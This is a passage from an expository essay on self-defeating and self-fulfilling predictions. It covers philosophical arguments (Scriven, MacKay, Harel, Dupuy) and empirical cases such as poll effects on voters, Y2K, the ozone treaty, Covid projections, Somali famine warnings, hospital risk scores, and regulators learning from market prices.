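Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some choices cannot be predicted even in secret. He first noted that predictions leak out. If an insurer reads a driver's record and turns him down, the driver can tell that the insurer expects another accident, even though the insurer hasn't said so. The driver may then take more care and prove the insurer wrong.

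A sufficiently clever person doesn't even need a leak. Scriven's argument concerns a predictor and a chooser:

1. The chooser is free to take any of the options, and cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which one to take.
2. The chooser knows everything the predictor knows, and has time to work out what it implies before choosing.
3. If that information implied that the chooser would take a particular option, the chooser would work this out and take a different one.

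Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or none at all, so nobody can rationally predict the choice from it. Sealing the prediction in an envelope doesn't help if the chooser can calculate what it is. As he put it, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." More information doesn't help either, because the chooser has it too. Scriven thought this refuted only the idea that determinism means predictability, and not determinism itself, because exact laws might still explain the choice after it has been made.

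In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson point out that Scriven assumes, without saying so, that the predictor and the chooser both have enough time to finish their calculations. He needs this assumption because if the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that this particular predictor was too slow. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe the assumption. To predict the chooser, the predictor has to follow the chooser's calculation, which is itself an attempt to follow the predictor's. If each needs at least one more step than the other takes, they cannot both finish. The secret prediction can be correct if only the chooser runs out of time, but a predictor that runs out of time can only guess.

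They grant that for every predictor there could be a chooser who escapes it, but it doesn't follow that one chooser could escape every predictor. Letting the chooser calculate for as long as necessary doesn't help Scriven either, because the predictor could then have unlimited time too, and neither would ever finish unless Scriven's hidden premise is true after all.

The objection succeeds, but only for predictions that are kept secret. Ismael's box reads the prediction from a slip and calculates nothing, so a faster computer wouldn't help the predictor. Likewise, the town can make the hydrologist's forecast of 0.8 false without understanding her model, because it only needs to hear the number.

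### Predictions that their subject would be wrong to believe

The British neuroscientist Donald MacKay thought that the problem affected everybody, even people with no wish to defy a prediction. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he imagines a person about to choose between porridge and prunes for breakfast. If the brain is a deterministic system, an observer with complete information could predict her choice correctly, as long as he kept the prediction to himself. If he shows it to her, reading it changes her brain, which is then no longer in the state from which he calculated. He can try to allow for this change, but then he has to allow for the effect of the revised prediction, and so on without end.

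MacKay assumes that a change of belief is a physical change in the brain. He also assumes that an observer calculates a prediction from a person's brain as it was before she heard the prediction, and that the observer cannot correct for the effect of her hearing it. From these premises, MacKay (1960) concludes in *Man as a Mechanism* that the prediction is not simply "the truth", because anyone would be right to believe the truth, but the prediction's subject "would be wrong to believe" it.

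The argument fails at its claim that the observer cannot correct for the effect of announcing a prediction. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, objects that a prediction could already include the effect of its own announcement, and so remain true when the person hears it. Fink offers this partly as an intuition, but Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem supports it wherever the response is continuous. The breakfast case hardly needs the theorem, since a person who likes porridge and doesn't mind the prediction will still eat porridge after hearing it. MacKay accepted that an observer could make such a correction for someone's breathing rate, but not for the part of the brain that takes in the description. He may be right that no one can give a person a complete and accurate description of that part, but a prediction about breakfast doesn't have to describe it, because many different brain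 states would lead the person to eat porridge.

MacKay's argument is stronger when it uses a stricter standard. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, MacKay (1970) asks which claims can require "unconditional assent", meaning that anyone who accepts the theory and the data is committed to the claim, like it or not. The date of an eclipse meets this standard, because doubting the date doesn't change it. The forecast of 0.47 for the uncertain council fails it, because the risk is 0.47 only if the council trusts the forecast. If the council dismisses the forecast and leaves the levee alone, the risk is 0.8, and the council was right to dismiss it. A stable forecast is accurate only for people who respond to it as the forecaster expected.

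### What makes a prediction reflexive?

Philosophers disagree about which of these cases belong together. Roger Buck set four conditions for a reflexive prediction. Two are the counterfactual condition and the requirement of something abnormal or unexpected, and the other two concern belief. The publicity must have been necessary for people to form the beliefs that led them to act, and the prediction must be one that they believed and acted on, or would have if they had heard it.

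In 1973 George Romanos proposed a purely causal definition of reflexive predictions, which does not mention belief. By his definition, a prediction is reflexive if the way someone words and spreads it helps make it true or false. Vetterling in 1976 and Kopec in 2011 adopted the definition but removed the part about wording, leaving only how the prediction spreads.

Harel thinks the causal definition includes too much. Suppose a scholar correctly predicts how many articles the open journals in a field will publish next year, and then publishes the prediction in one of those journals. This raises the total by one and makes the prediction false, even if nobody reads or believes it. The definition counts this as a self-defeating prediction, but it has little in common with a flood warning.

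Harel accepts Buck's emphasis on belief but objects to his emphasis on publicity, because people can read a forecast, dismiss it, and come to believe it years later without anyone republishing it. When comparing a theory's earlier and later predictions, Harel therefore considers whether people believed the later one and whether their reaction was enough to make it false, not how it was published.

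This describes the wheat growers well, since each of them believes that the price will fall and plants something else, but it fits a heeded warning less well. A town that believed it would flood no matter what it did would have no reason to pay for a levee. A town that builds one believes that it will probably flood *if it does nothing*, which is the counterfactual forecast. In that sense, people who prevent a disaster never quite believed the prediction that it would happen.

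### Weak, strong and vicious reactions

Harel divides self-defeating reactivity into three kinds, based on whether anyone could have predicted the reaction and whether people react in order to make the prediction false.

| Kind | Could anyone predict the reaction? | Is falsifying the prediction the aim? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | yes | no | growers switch away from wheat |
| Strong | no | no | an engineer invents a way to stop an asteroid |
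| Vicious | either | yes | growers cut production to discredit an official |

When people react only weakly to a forecast, there is always a public prediction that would come true, unless their response jumps in the wrong place. Scriven had described such a jump in elections. Suppose 54% of voters favour a candidate, but some of her supporters, 6% of the electorate, want her to get a respectable result without winning. If a forecast shows her winning, they vote for her opponent and she gets 48%. If it shows her losing, they stay with her and she gets 54%. No published forecast of her share can be right. If only 3% felt this way, a forecast of a win would leave her with 51%, so a forecast of 51% would be right.

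According to Harel, strong reactions like the engineer's in the asteroid story always rule out a true public prediction because nobody can foresee them. But if the physicist had announced that the asteroid would miss, nobody would have tried to stop it and it would have hit. Neither announcement could have come true, even if everyone had foreseen the invention. The story has the same structure as a flood with an unheeded risk of 1 and a residual risk of 0. The engineer's creativity also prevents the physicist from making the right prediction in private. Harel accepts that creative acts are just as unpredictable when nobody has published a forecast.

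In Harel's example of a vicious reaction, an official fixes the price of wheat and predicts how much growers will produce at that price. The growers want a higher price, so they deliberately produce less than predicted, at some loss to themselves, so that the shortage makes the official look incompetent and the minister steps in. Harel suggests that this may explain some of the shortages that follow real price caps, but admits that it would be hard to verify because firms would hide what they were doing.

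Harel models the conflict as a two-stage game in which the scientist announces a value and the growers then choose the actual one. The growers can always choose a different value and prefer to, so the announcement is always false. Grunberg and Modigliani had compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show her coin first, and had thought it unimportant in practice.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that the growers control the outcome and always gain by proving the scientist wrong. Scriven had stated the second assumption explicitly, requiring that the chooser gain more from defying the prediction than they could lose by taking a worse option. If a smaller harvest would cost the growers more than they could hope to gain from a higher price later, they will let a correct prediction come true.

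Harel concludes that self-defeating reactivity makes prediction impossible in at least some cases. This is right about predictions announced to the people who react, but too strong as a claim about prediction in general. Harel's argument assumes that a perfect prediction is possible when nobody reacts to it, and weak reactions are predictable by definition. An economist who learns of the growers' plan can still predict the shortage in a sealed letter. A private prediction fails only when people respond in a way nobody could have foreseen.

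### Announcing a catastrophe as fate

In his 2002 book *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposes "enlightened doomsaying", a way to make a warning both believable and consistent. Dupuy thinks that people often know enough about a coming catastrophe but don't believe what they know. As long as it is only one possible future among several, it doesn't seem real to them and they don't act. He therefore proposes treating the catastrophe as already fixed in the future, so that people will believe in it and act to avoid it.

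If people avoid the catastrophe, it was not fated. Dupuy answers this problem by distinguishing two ways of thinking about time. In ordinary planning, the future branches and people choose a branch. In what he calls projected time, people take the future as fixed and react to it, and a future is possible only if their reaction to it brings it about. This is essentially the condition for a stable forecast, *r*(*p*) = *p*, and a catastrophe that people are certain to prevent cannot meet it.

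Dupuy's solution, modeled on nuclear deterrence, is to leave a small chance that prevention fails. If deterrence were certain to work, nobody would have to fear nuclear war. Because deterrence could fail by accident, war remains part of the future, and the fear of it makes deterrence work nearly all the time.

In the flood example, this small chance is the residual risk. The hydrologist would announce that the flood is part of the town's future, with a weight of 0.1. If the town treats the weight as a probability, the announcement is the same as the stable warning in the nervous town example, and the town with a threshold of 0.5 would ignore it. Dupuy denies that the weight is an ordinary probability, because projected time does not contain separate futures, one of which happens by chance. But then the hydrologist relies on the word "fated" to make people act when a risk of 0.1 would not.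 If they act because they think the flood is nearly certain, their belief is false and the warning is no longer accurate.

Dupuy's proposal works better for nuclear war. The losses would be so great that people might make large sacrifices to avoid even a 1% risk, so a warning could be both accurate and effective. However, a forecaster could then publish the 1% estimate without mentioning fate.

Calling a disaster fated also has practical drawbacks. People who believe the forecast may give up instead of acting. Governments face many possible catastrophes, and a precaution against one can make another more likely. If forecasters call them all fated, a government cannot tell which to spend money on first. And if the hydrologist says every year that a flood is fated, but the reinforced levee keeps the town dry in nine springs out of ten, residents may well stop believing her.

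## How often do real forecasts and warnings defeat themselves?

Nobody has counted how often forecasts and warnings defeat themselves. No register lists every public warning and what people did about it, and the cases people remember are a biased sample. Researchers have instead tried to measure how much people's responses changed the outcome for particular kinds of forecast. Elections are the easiest place to do this, because an experimenter can show a poll to some voters and hide it from others.

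### Simon's election model

Polls can shift votes toward the leading party, which is called a bandwagon effect and makes a forecast that the leader will win partly self-fulfilling. They can also shift votes toward a trailing party, which is called an underdog effect and makes the same forecast partly self-defeating.

Herbert Simon's 1954 model is the response function with vote shares in place of probabilities. Suppose 55% of voters intend to support a candidate, and her support falls by 0.2 points for each point by which the published forecast exceeds 50. After a forecast of *p*, her share is

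*V*(*p*) = 55 − 0.2(*p* − 50).

If a pollster publishes 55, the candidate gets 54. The forecast is stable when *V*(*p*) = *p*, which gives 1.2*p* = 65, so *p* is about 54.2. A pollster unaware of underdog effects would miss by one point. That miss would be very hard to notice, because an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points.

The forecast of 55 would make her lose only if each point of forecast lead over 50 reduced her support by more than one point. Even then, the stable forecast would show her winning. If each point of forecast lead reduces her support by *k* points, her lead at the stable forecast is 5/(1 + *k*), which is positive however large *k* is.

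A strong enough bandwagon effect can create more than one stable forecast. If each point of forecast lead gains her 0.2 points, the only stable forecast is 56.25. If each point gains her 1.5, and her share cannot go below 0 or above 100, any forecast of 0, 40 or 100 would come true, so a pollster could choose the winner without publishing anything false. No real electorate seems to respond anywhere near that strongly.

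### Do voters favour the underdog?

Some of the best evidence that real forecasts defeat themselves comes from India, where constituencies in a large state can vote on different days over several weeks. Until a ban took effect in February 2010, the media could publish exit polls while some constituencies were still waiting to vote. *Voting for the Underdog or Jumping on the Bandwagon?* (Chatterjee and Kamal, 2019) compares states that vote in several phases with states that vote on a single day, before and after the ban. The single-day states serve as a control because their voters have finished by the time any exit poll appears. Relative to those states, the ban raised the winner's share by about 3.5 points in national elections and 2.9 points in state elections, so exit polls had apparently been reducing front-runners' shares by about that much.

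The state result is fragile. It comes from four states, and only Bihar voted in phases, so anything else that changed in Bihar between its two elections would look like an effect of the ban. Without statistical controls for things like population and literacy, the estimate falls to 0.7 points, which is smaller than its standard error. The national result, from five elections between 1998 and 2014, is more robust, at 2.5 points without controls.

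Even the national result is an unusual underdog effect. The ban made no clear difference to runners-up, and the winners' extra votes came mostly from candidates who finished third or lower. Chatterjee and Kamal suggest that some people cast protest votes for fringe candidates, which is different from helping the main challenger catch up. The effect would also seldom change who won, because the average winner in their data won by about 12 points.

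Most experiments find the opposite. *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour* (Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that divided 3,011 Danish voters at random into five groups. Four groups each read an invented newspaper article about a poll, and the fifth read nothing. In two of the articles, the Social Democrats, then at about 21%, had gained or lost five points, and in the other two, the Conservatives, then at about 4%, had gained or lost two. For both parties, people who read about a gain were more likely to say they would vote for the party than people who read about a loss. Reading about a loss had no statistically clear effect compared with reading nothing. If sympathy for a struggling party were common, it should have raised support among those who read about a loss, but an earlier article on the experiment, *How do opinion polls affect voters?* (Dahlgaard,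 Hansen and colleagues, 2015), reported no support for an underdog effect.

The Danish voters only had to say what they would do, whereas participants in *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (Farjam, 2021) voted on how to divide $1,200 of real money among political organisations. Votes for the most popular option rose by 7% on average when participants saw polls.

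The largest effects come from real votes in Brazil's 2018 presidential election. Faulty fingerprint readers caused such long queues that some people voted after officials had begun announcing results. Seeing the results raised support for the front-runner, Jair Bolsonaro, by an estimated 6 points in the first round and 12 in the run-off. But these voters had seen official counts, which are more convincing than any poll, and in the run-off only about one voting machine in 400 was still in use that late.

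Other studies find that polls have almost no effect on voters' choices. Fleitas (1971), in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects in Minimal-Information Elections*, reported that poll results alone did not make participants switch to either the leader or the underdog. Unkelbach, John and Vogel (2022), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, matched published polls with interviews from the 55 days before Germany's 2021 election. They found no bandwagon effect for any party except possibly the Social Democrats.

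Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, offer one reason for the disagreement. If some voters switch to the leading party while a similar number leave it, the totals hardly move even though polls have changed many votes. They followed 1,007 Polish voters through the 2019 parliamentary election and found that people who knew little about politics were more likely to switch to a leading party, while those who cared most about fairness were more likely to switch to a trailing one. A forecaster needs only the net effect of these switches, because only that enters *V*(*p*).

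Forecasts that give a probability of winning may work differently from polls, because they can affect whether people vote. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found that Americans who saw a candidate's probability of winning were more certain of the result than those who saw the equivalent vote share. In a game with small payments, participants also voted less often when the odds were more lopsided. A forecast of near-certain victory could therefore hurt the favourite if her supporters are the ones who stay at home. No one knows whether this has ever decided a real election.

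The net effect is usually a few points at most, and it more often helps the leader than the underdog. Dahlgaard and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the earlier literature, including a 2008 meta-analysis by Sibylle Hardmeier. A few points can still decide an election. Krause and Gahn note in *How powerful are polls in influencing election outcomes?* that more than a quarter of parliamentary elections in the European Union since 2000 have been decided by less than 2.5 points. In Simon's model, though, the effect shrinks as the race tightens. With the 0.2-point response, a forecast of 51 lowers the leader's share by only 0.2 points. So underdog effects are probably too small to make a competent forecast badly wrong, and they should be weakest in close elections, where they could most easily change the result.

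### The Year 2000 problem

Voters respond to a poll in opposite directions, but almost everyone wants to avoid a disaster, so responses to a disaster warning tend to add up instead of cancelling out. Their effect is also harder to measure, because a town that reinforces its levee and stays dry that spring might have stayed dry anyway. Measuring the effect requires a comparison, such as a place that ignored the warning.

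The Year 2000 problem arose because many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year. In the 1990s, programmers warned that on 1 January 2000 these programs would treat the new year as 1900. Some forecasters expected billing errors, and others expected power grids and banks to fail. By a common estimate, companies and governments spent at least $300 billion worldwide on checking and rewriting software. When the new year began, the faults were scattered and mostly minor.

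Italy, Russia and South Korea had started late and spent much less, and they had little trouble either. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin emphasised such comparisons and added that many small businesses and schools had also prepared little and fared well. These cases are evidence for the sceptic who doubts that preparation prevented the trouble.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the countries that spent little benefited from the ones that spent a lot. When a large software company corrected a product, customers everywhere got the correction. Some of the low-spending countries also relied less on computers, and those that started late could use what others had learned.

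The fault was real. At a hospital in Sheffield, England, an uncorrected program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. Without the repairs, there would surely have been many more failures like this, so the warnings of widespread software errors probably did defeat themselves. The warnings that whole power grids would collapse look more like false alarms, because the grids kept running even where people had done little to protect them.

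### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which became known as the ozone hole. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and tightened it several times, eventually phasing out nearly all CFC production. Ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere peaked in the 1990s and has fallen since. According to the United Nations assessment of 2022, ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level around 2066.

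We can't observe a world that never regulated CFCs, so the comparison has to come from a model. *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) simulated an atmosphere in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated atmosphere had lost 17% of the world's ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The exact figures depend on the assumed growth rate, which nobody can check. The chemistry is much better established, because scientists have tested it against decades of measurements.

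The same conclusion is supported by what happened when compliance slipped: the atmosphere changed in the direction the original warning implied. From about 2012, the decline of CFC-11, one of the main gases, slowed by roughly half. Researchers traced much of the excess gas to new emissions from eastern China, and emissions dropped again after the authorities there acted.

The ozone warning may be the best-documented case of a warning that prevented what it described, yet few people call it a failed forecast. This is probably partly because the Antarctic hole appeared before the response took full effect, so the public saw that the danger was real. The harm also grew slowly enough for the treaty to work despite coming thirteen years after the first warning.

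### Early projections of Covid-19

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published projections usually called Report 9. They estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody took any precautions, a scenario they called unlikely. Britain went into lockdown a week later and had recorded roughly 40,000 deaths by the end of August. Critics took the gap as proof that the model was wrong, while defenders took it as proof that the lockdown had worked.

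Sweden is the usual comparison, because it kept restrictions fairly light that spring. By the end of June its recorded death rate was about five times Denmark's and more than ten times Norway's, which suggests that earlier or stricter measures saved lives. But Sweden's death toll was also far below what a projection without precautions would give, and Swedes had changed their behaviour even though they were never ordered to stay at home.

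Most Americans who stopped going out also did so without being ordered to. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) used mobile-phone records to compare visits to similar businesses on either side of boundaries between places with different rules. Visits fell by about 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points.

In the flood example, the risk if nobody acts is the same as the risk if nobody hears the forecast, because the hydrologist is the town's only source of information. The two risks were different in March 2020, when people could see on television what was happening in Italian hospitals. Many would have stayed at home if Report 9 had never appeared, and governments would probably have acted too, though perhaps later. The figure of 510,000 was an estimate of deaths if nobody acted, and it was much too high as an estimate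 of deaths without the report. Comparing it with the 40,000 deaths therefore gives the report credit for precautions that people took for other reasons.

Some forecasters avoided this problem by looking only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid-19 forecasting project that kept to horizons so brief that new public health measures would hardly affect the numbers. Such forecasts can be scored in the usual way. But if no response can change the figure in time, the forecast can't help prevent what it describes, though a hospital can still use it to decide how many beds to prepare.

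### Famine warnings in Somalia

Somalia has had something close to a repeated trial of famine warnings. The US government set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) after the Ethiopian famine of the 1980s. In the second half of 2010, FEWS NET began warning of a severe food crisis in Somalia. Most of the aid money arrived only after the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011. About 258,000 people died.

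In January 2017, after more failed rains, FEWS NET warned that Somalia was again at risk of famine. This time donors paid early, and aid was reaching millions of people within months. The United Nations never declared a famine. Researchers later estimated that there were about 45,000 excess deaths in 2017 and 2018, less than a fifth of the earlier toll.

Other things besides early aid differed between 2011 and 2017. In 2011 the armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the worst-hit area and had banned many aid agencies from it, and by 2017 it held less territory. The droughts themselves also differed. Still, feeding millions of people several months sooner very likely made a difference, and the comparison is stronger than most because the country, the type of hazard and the warning system were the same.

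The 2011 warning came true because the response came too late. Anyone who scored the two warnings by whether they came true would rate the 2011 warning above the 2017 one, even though FEWS NET's work did less good in 2011.

FEWS NET partly addresses this problem. Its projections include only food aid that is already under way or that donors have planned and funded and seem likely to deliver, so they leave out any extra aid the projection itself might prompt. On its maps, an exclamation mark shows where conditions would probably be worse without aid, which helps readers distinguish these districts from ones that are safe without it.

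### Risk scores in hospitals

Deployed prediction models produce thousands of warnings, which should make self-defeat much easier to study. Many hospitals use software to estimate each patient's risk of dying or deteriorating, so that staff can help the patients who need it most. If staff succeed, the high-risk patients survive and the software's predictions for them appear wrong.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients out of 1,000. Without extra care, 40% of the flagged patients and 5% of the rest would die. A standard measure of accuracy is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, counting ties as half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. If nobody acts on the flags, this model has an AUC of about 0.70. If extra care halves the death rate among flagged patients, the AUC drops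 to about 0.61. If the care is so good that only 5% of them die, the AUC is exactly 0.5, no better than a coin toss, even though acting on the flags prevented 35 deaths.

In *Prognostic Models Will Be Victims of Their Own Success, Unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued that the better a model and the treatment it prompts, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. They wanted hospitals to include treatment in the models and to keep monitoring their performance after installation.

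Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, estimated how large the damage might be. They took records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston and simulated what would happen if doctors acted on a model's warnings, varying how often they acted and how well the treatment worked. One experiment began with a model that predicts kidney injury. A second model, for deaths, then learned from patients whose care the first had already changed. With both versions set to catch 90% of deaths, the later mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, its ability to leave patients who will survive unflagged. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. (They also studied retraining a model on such altered records, which raises problems of its own.)

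These are simulations, and the ranges are wide because it is unclear how often doctors follow a score or how much it helps when they do. Evidence from working hospitals is scarcer. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) studied an alert system that Kaiser Permanente introduced in 19 Californian hospitals, one after another. It compared patients who triggered an alert with similar patients in hospitals where the system was not yet switched on, who would have triggered one but whose forecasts staff did not see. After adjustment for other differences, patients whose alerts reached the staff were 16% less likely to die within 30 days.

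That is a large benefit for patients, but it makes the forecast only modestly inaccurate. A score that exactly matched the death rate in hospitals without alerts would overstate it by about a fifth in hospitals with them. By contrast, the hydrologist's forecast of 0.8 was eight times the true risk once the town had reinforced its levee. Few medical treatments are as effective as that levee, so most clinical warnings can only partly defeat themselves.

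A model can also harm patients while remaining accurate after doctors start using it. *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) describes a model that predicts how long cancer patients will live after treatment. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with poor predictions, those patients die sooner, as predicted, even if treatment would have helped them. The paper also shows that a model with good calibration both before and after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes, and so doesn't help them decide whom to treat. A hospital that requires good calibration at both times therefore excludes the models that would help with those decisions.

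### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Some accurate warnings make almost no difference. Wisconsin's public schools use a Dropout Early Warning System that estimates each middle-grade pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues studied nearly a decade of its records in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023).

The system sorted pupils well, as those with worse scores graduated less often. To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off at which the system labels a pupil high-risk. These pupils are nearly identical, but only those on one side get the label, so any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would be due to the label. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

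The news organisation The Markup reported in 2023 that nearly three quarters of the system's predictions that a pupil would not graduate on time were wrong. The comparison at the cut-off makes it very unlikely that these warnings defeated themselves by prompting teachers to help the pupils. Most of those pupils would have graduated without the label, and were flagged because the threshold for a warning was low.

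Perdomo and colleagues found that a pupil's school and district largely determined the risk of dropping out. They argue that directing help to whole schools in poor districts would work about as well as picking out individual pupils. The scores changed little because teachers in those districts mostly knew already that many of their pupils were in trouble, and a score did not bring them the money or staff to help.

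### Belief, means and time

For a warning to defeat itself completely, people have to believe it, be able to prevent the disaster, and do so in time. In the flood example, let *x* be the probability that the town believes the forecast of 0.8. If it does, let *y* be the probability that it can pay for the work, and if it can, let *z* be the probability that it finishes before the river rises. The risk after publication is then

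0.8 − 0.7*xyz*.

The three probabilities multiply, so a single low one is enough to make a timely response unlikely. If each is 0.8, the town has only about a one-half chance of reinforcing its levee in time, and the risk of a flood is 0.44. That risk is far below the hydrologist's forecast but still close to one half.

The Wisconsin schools had a low *y*, and Somalia in 2011 had a low *z*. The ozone treaty had all three in its favour. Governments came to accept the science, industry found substitutes for CFCs, and the damage built up slowly. Sudden disasters seldom allow that much time, and a forecaster who wants her warning heeded has to publish it early, when she is least able to tell whether it is right.

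## What happens when officials take their warnings from markets?

Officials often look to financial markets for warnings, because traders have money at stake and some of them know things that officials don't. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) cites a 1984 study suggesting that orange juice futures prices predict the weather better than the US National Weather Service does. It also cites evidence that American bank supervisors make substantial use of market prices when judging a bank's condition.

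A market resembles an oracle rewarded for accuracy, because traders profit by buying shares for less than they turn out to be worth or selling them for more, and that worth includes the effect of anything officials do. If officials are going to rescue a bank, a trader who values it as though nobody will help loses money.

### A bank with no accurate price

Suppose a share in a weak bank is worth $40 if the regulator leaves the bank alone and $70 if the regulator rescues it. The regulator knows only the share price, and rescues the bank whenever the price is below $60. No price can then be accurate, because any price below $60 triggers the rescue, which makes the share worth $70, while any other price leaves the bank without a rescue and the share worth $40. The bank has the same problem as the town with a threshold of 0.5, except that here a low number is the warning.

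Traders cannot settle on a price. At $59 they expect a rescue, so they buy. Their buying pushes the price up to $60, which cancels the rescue, and then they all want to sell.

Some weaker banks do have an accurate price. If a share is worth $20 without a rescue and $50 with one, a price of $50 is a stable warning, because it triggers the rescue and is also correct. But this works only if the share would still be worth less than the $60 trigger after the rescue. If a rescue always adds $30, shares worth at least $30 but less than $60 without one have no accurate price, because a rescue would lift them to $60 or more.

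If the regulator dropped the fixed trigger and tried to interpret the price instead, it would not know whether to rescue a bank trading at $70. Traders might price a weak bank at $70 because they expect a rescue, but a healthy bank whose shares are worth $70 without any help trades at the same price, and the regulator has no way to tell the two banks apart.

### Central banks and private forecasts

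Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found a similar problem in central banking. Some economists had proposed that a central bank set policy using private forecasts of inflation, either those that professional forecasters publish or those implied by the prices of financial assets. The bank would tighten policy when the forecast was above the target and loosen it when the forecast was below.

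Suppose a central bank targets 2% inflation and its policy works perfectly. Forecasters then always predict 2%, because they trust the bank to offset whatever happens to the economy. But a constant forecast gives the bank no information about what to offset. If the bank has no other information, it doesn't know whether to raise or lower interest rates, and inflation will not stay at 2%.

Bernanke and Woodford studied this in a model where prices adjust slowly and shocks hit both supply and demand. They looked for a rational expectations equilibrium, in which people's forecasts are correct on average given how everyone, including the central bank, responds to them. This extends the idea of a stable forecast to a whole economy. When the central bank strictly targets private forecasts, there is typically no such equilibrium. Looser rules based on forecasts often allow more than one, so several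 different sets of expectations could each come true. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank still needs its own explicit model of the economy.

### When can a regulator learn from a price?

Bond and colleagues worked out when this kind of problem arises for a single firm. In their model, traders know the firm's fundamental value, which is what it is worth if nobody intervenes. An official sees the market price and also has a private estimate of the fundamental value, which is never wrong by more than a fixed amount, κ. Intervening costs the official something, so the official wants to do it only when the fundamental value is below some cut-off. In a simplified version of their model, the price is

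price = fundamental value + (probability of intervention × gain from intervention).

In equilibrium, the price must be correct given what the official will do, and the official must be making the best decision given the price and the private estimate.

If intervention lowers the value of the security, as when a regulator sells off a failing bank's assets to repay depositors, weaker banks always have lower prices, so the official can work out the fundamental value from the price alone. Doing so becomes difficult when intervention helps the firm, as a rescue does.

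In the bank example, suppose the regulator wants to rescue banks with a fundamental value below $60 and has no private information. If the weak bank, worth $40, and the healthy bank, worth $70, traded at the same price, the regulator would have to treat them alike. The healthy bank would then be worth $30 more, so their prices would differ. But if their prices differ, the regulator can tell which is which and will rescue only the weak bank. Both are then worth $70, so their prices should be the same. Each possibility contradicts itself, so there is no equilibrium. Tossing a coin to decide on a rescue doesn't help, because the regulator would still have to give banks with the same price the same odds.

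In practice, trading could stop when there is no equilibrium. Bond and colleagues show this in a simple trading game, where dealers refuse to quote prices for some banks because the dealers would lose money at any price.

The regulator's own information can solve the problem. Two banks that share a price are $30 apart in fundamental value, so the regulator can tell them apart if its estimate of that value is accurate to within κ, with κ below $15. Suppose bank examiners can estimate the value to within $10. They put one bank at $62, and it trades at $85. The price fits either a bank worth $55 that traders expect the regulator to rescue or a bank worth $85 that needs no help. The examiners' estimate rules out $85, so the bank is worth $55 and the regulator should rescue it. The regulator needs both the price and the estimate, because the price is ambiguous and an estimate of $62 alone would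 have led it not to rescue the bank.

If the examiners can be wrong by $20, an estimate of $55 fits both the $40 bank and the $70 bank, and there is again no equilibrium. Bond and colleagues conclude that market prices cannot replace a regulator's own investigations. Even though traders in their model know the fundamental value exactly, the regulator still needs separate information to work out how much of the price reflects the bank's condition and how much reflects the expected rescue.

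When accuracy is only just inside the limit, Bond and colleagues find additional equilibria in which the regulator makes mistakes. A regulator that watches share prices can rescue too many banks. If traders expect it to rescue some banks just above the cut-off, the share prices of those banks rise to match those of banks just below it. The regulator can't tell such similar banks apart, so it rescues some that didn't need it, as traders expected. If the regulator watches bond prices instead, it can rescue too few.

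### Other ways to make prices informative

Bond and colleagues examine several remedies for a regulator whose information is not good enough. Watching both share and bond prices removes the mistaken equilibria, because one kind of price rules out those with too many rescues and the other rules out those with too few. Publishing the regulator's estimate before trading begins also removes them, although banks may then be less open with their examiners. Neither remedy helps if the estimate is too poor to tell apart banks with the same price.

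A prediction market would help no matter how poor the estimate is. Suppose traders can also buy a ticket that pays $1 if the regulator rescues the bank and nothing otherwise. If the shares trade at $70, a ticket price near $1 means the bank is weak and traders expect a rescue, while a price near zero means the bank is healthy. In the model, this lets the regulator make the right decision every time. Everyone must be able to observe and verify the intervention, which is a reasonable assumption for a public rescue but less so for quiet pressure on a bank's managers.

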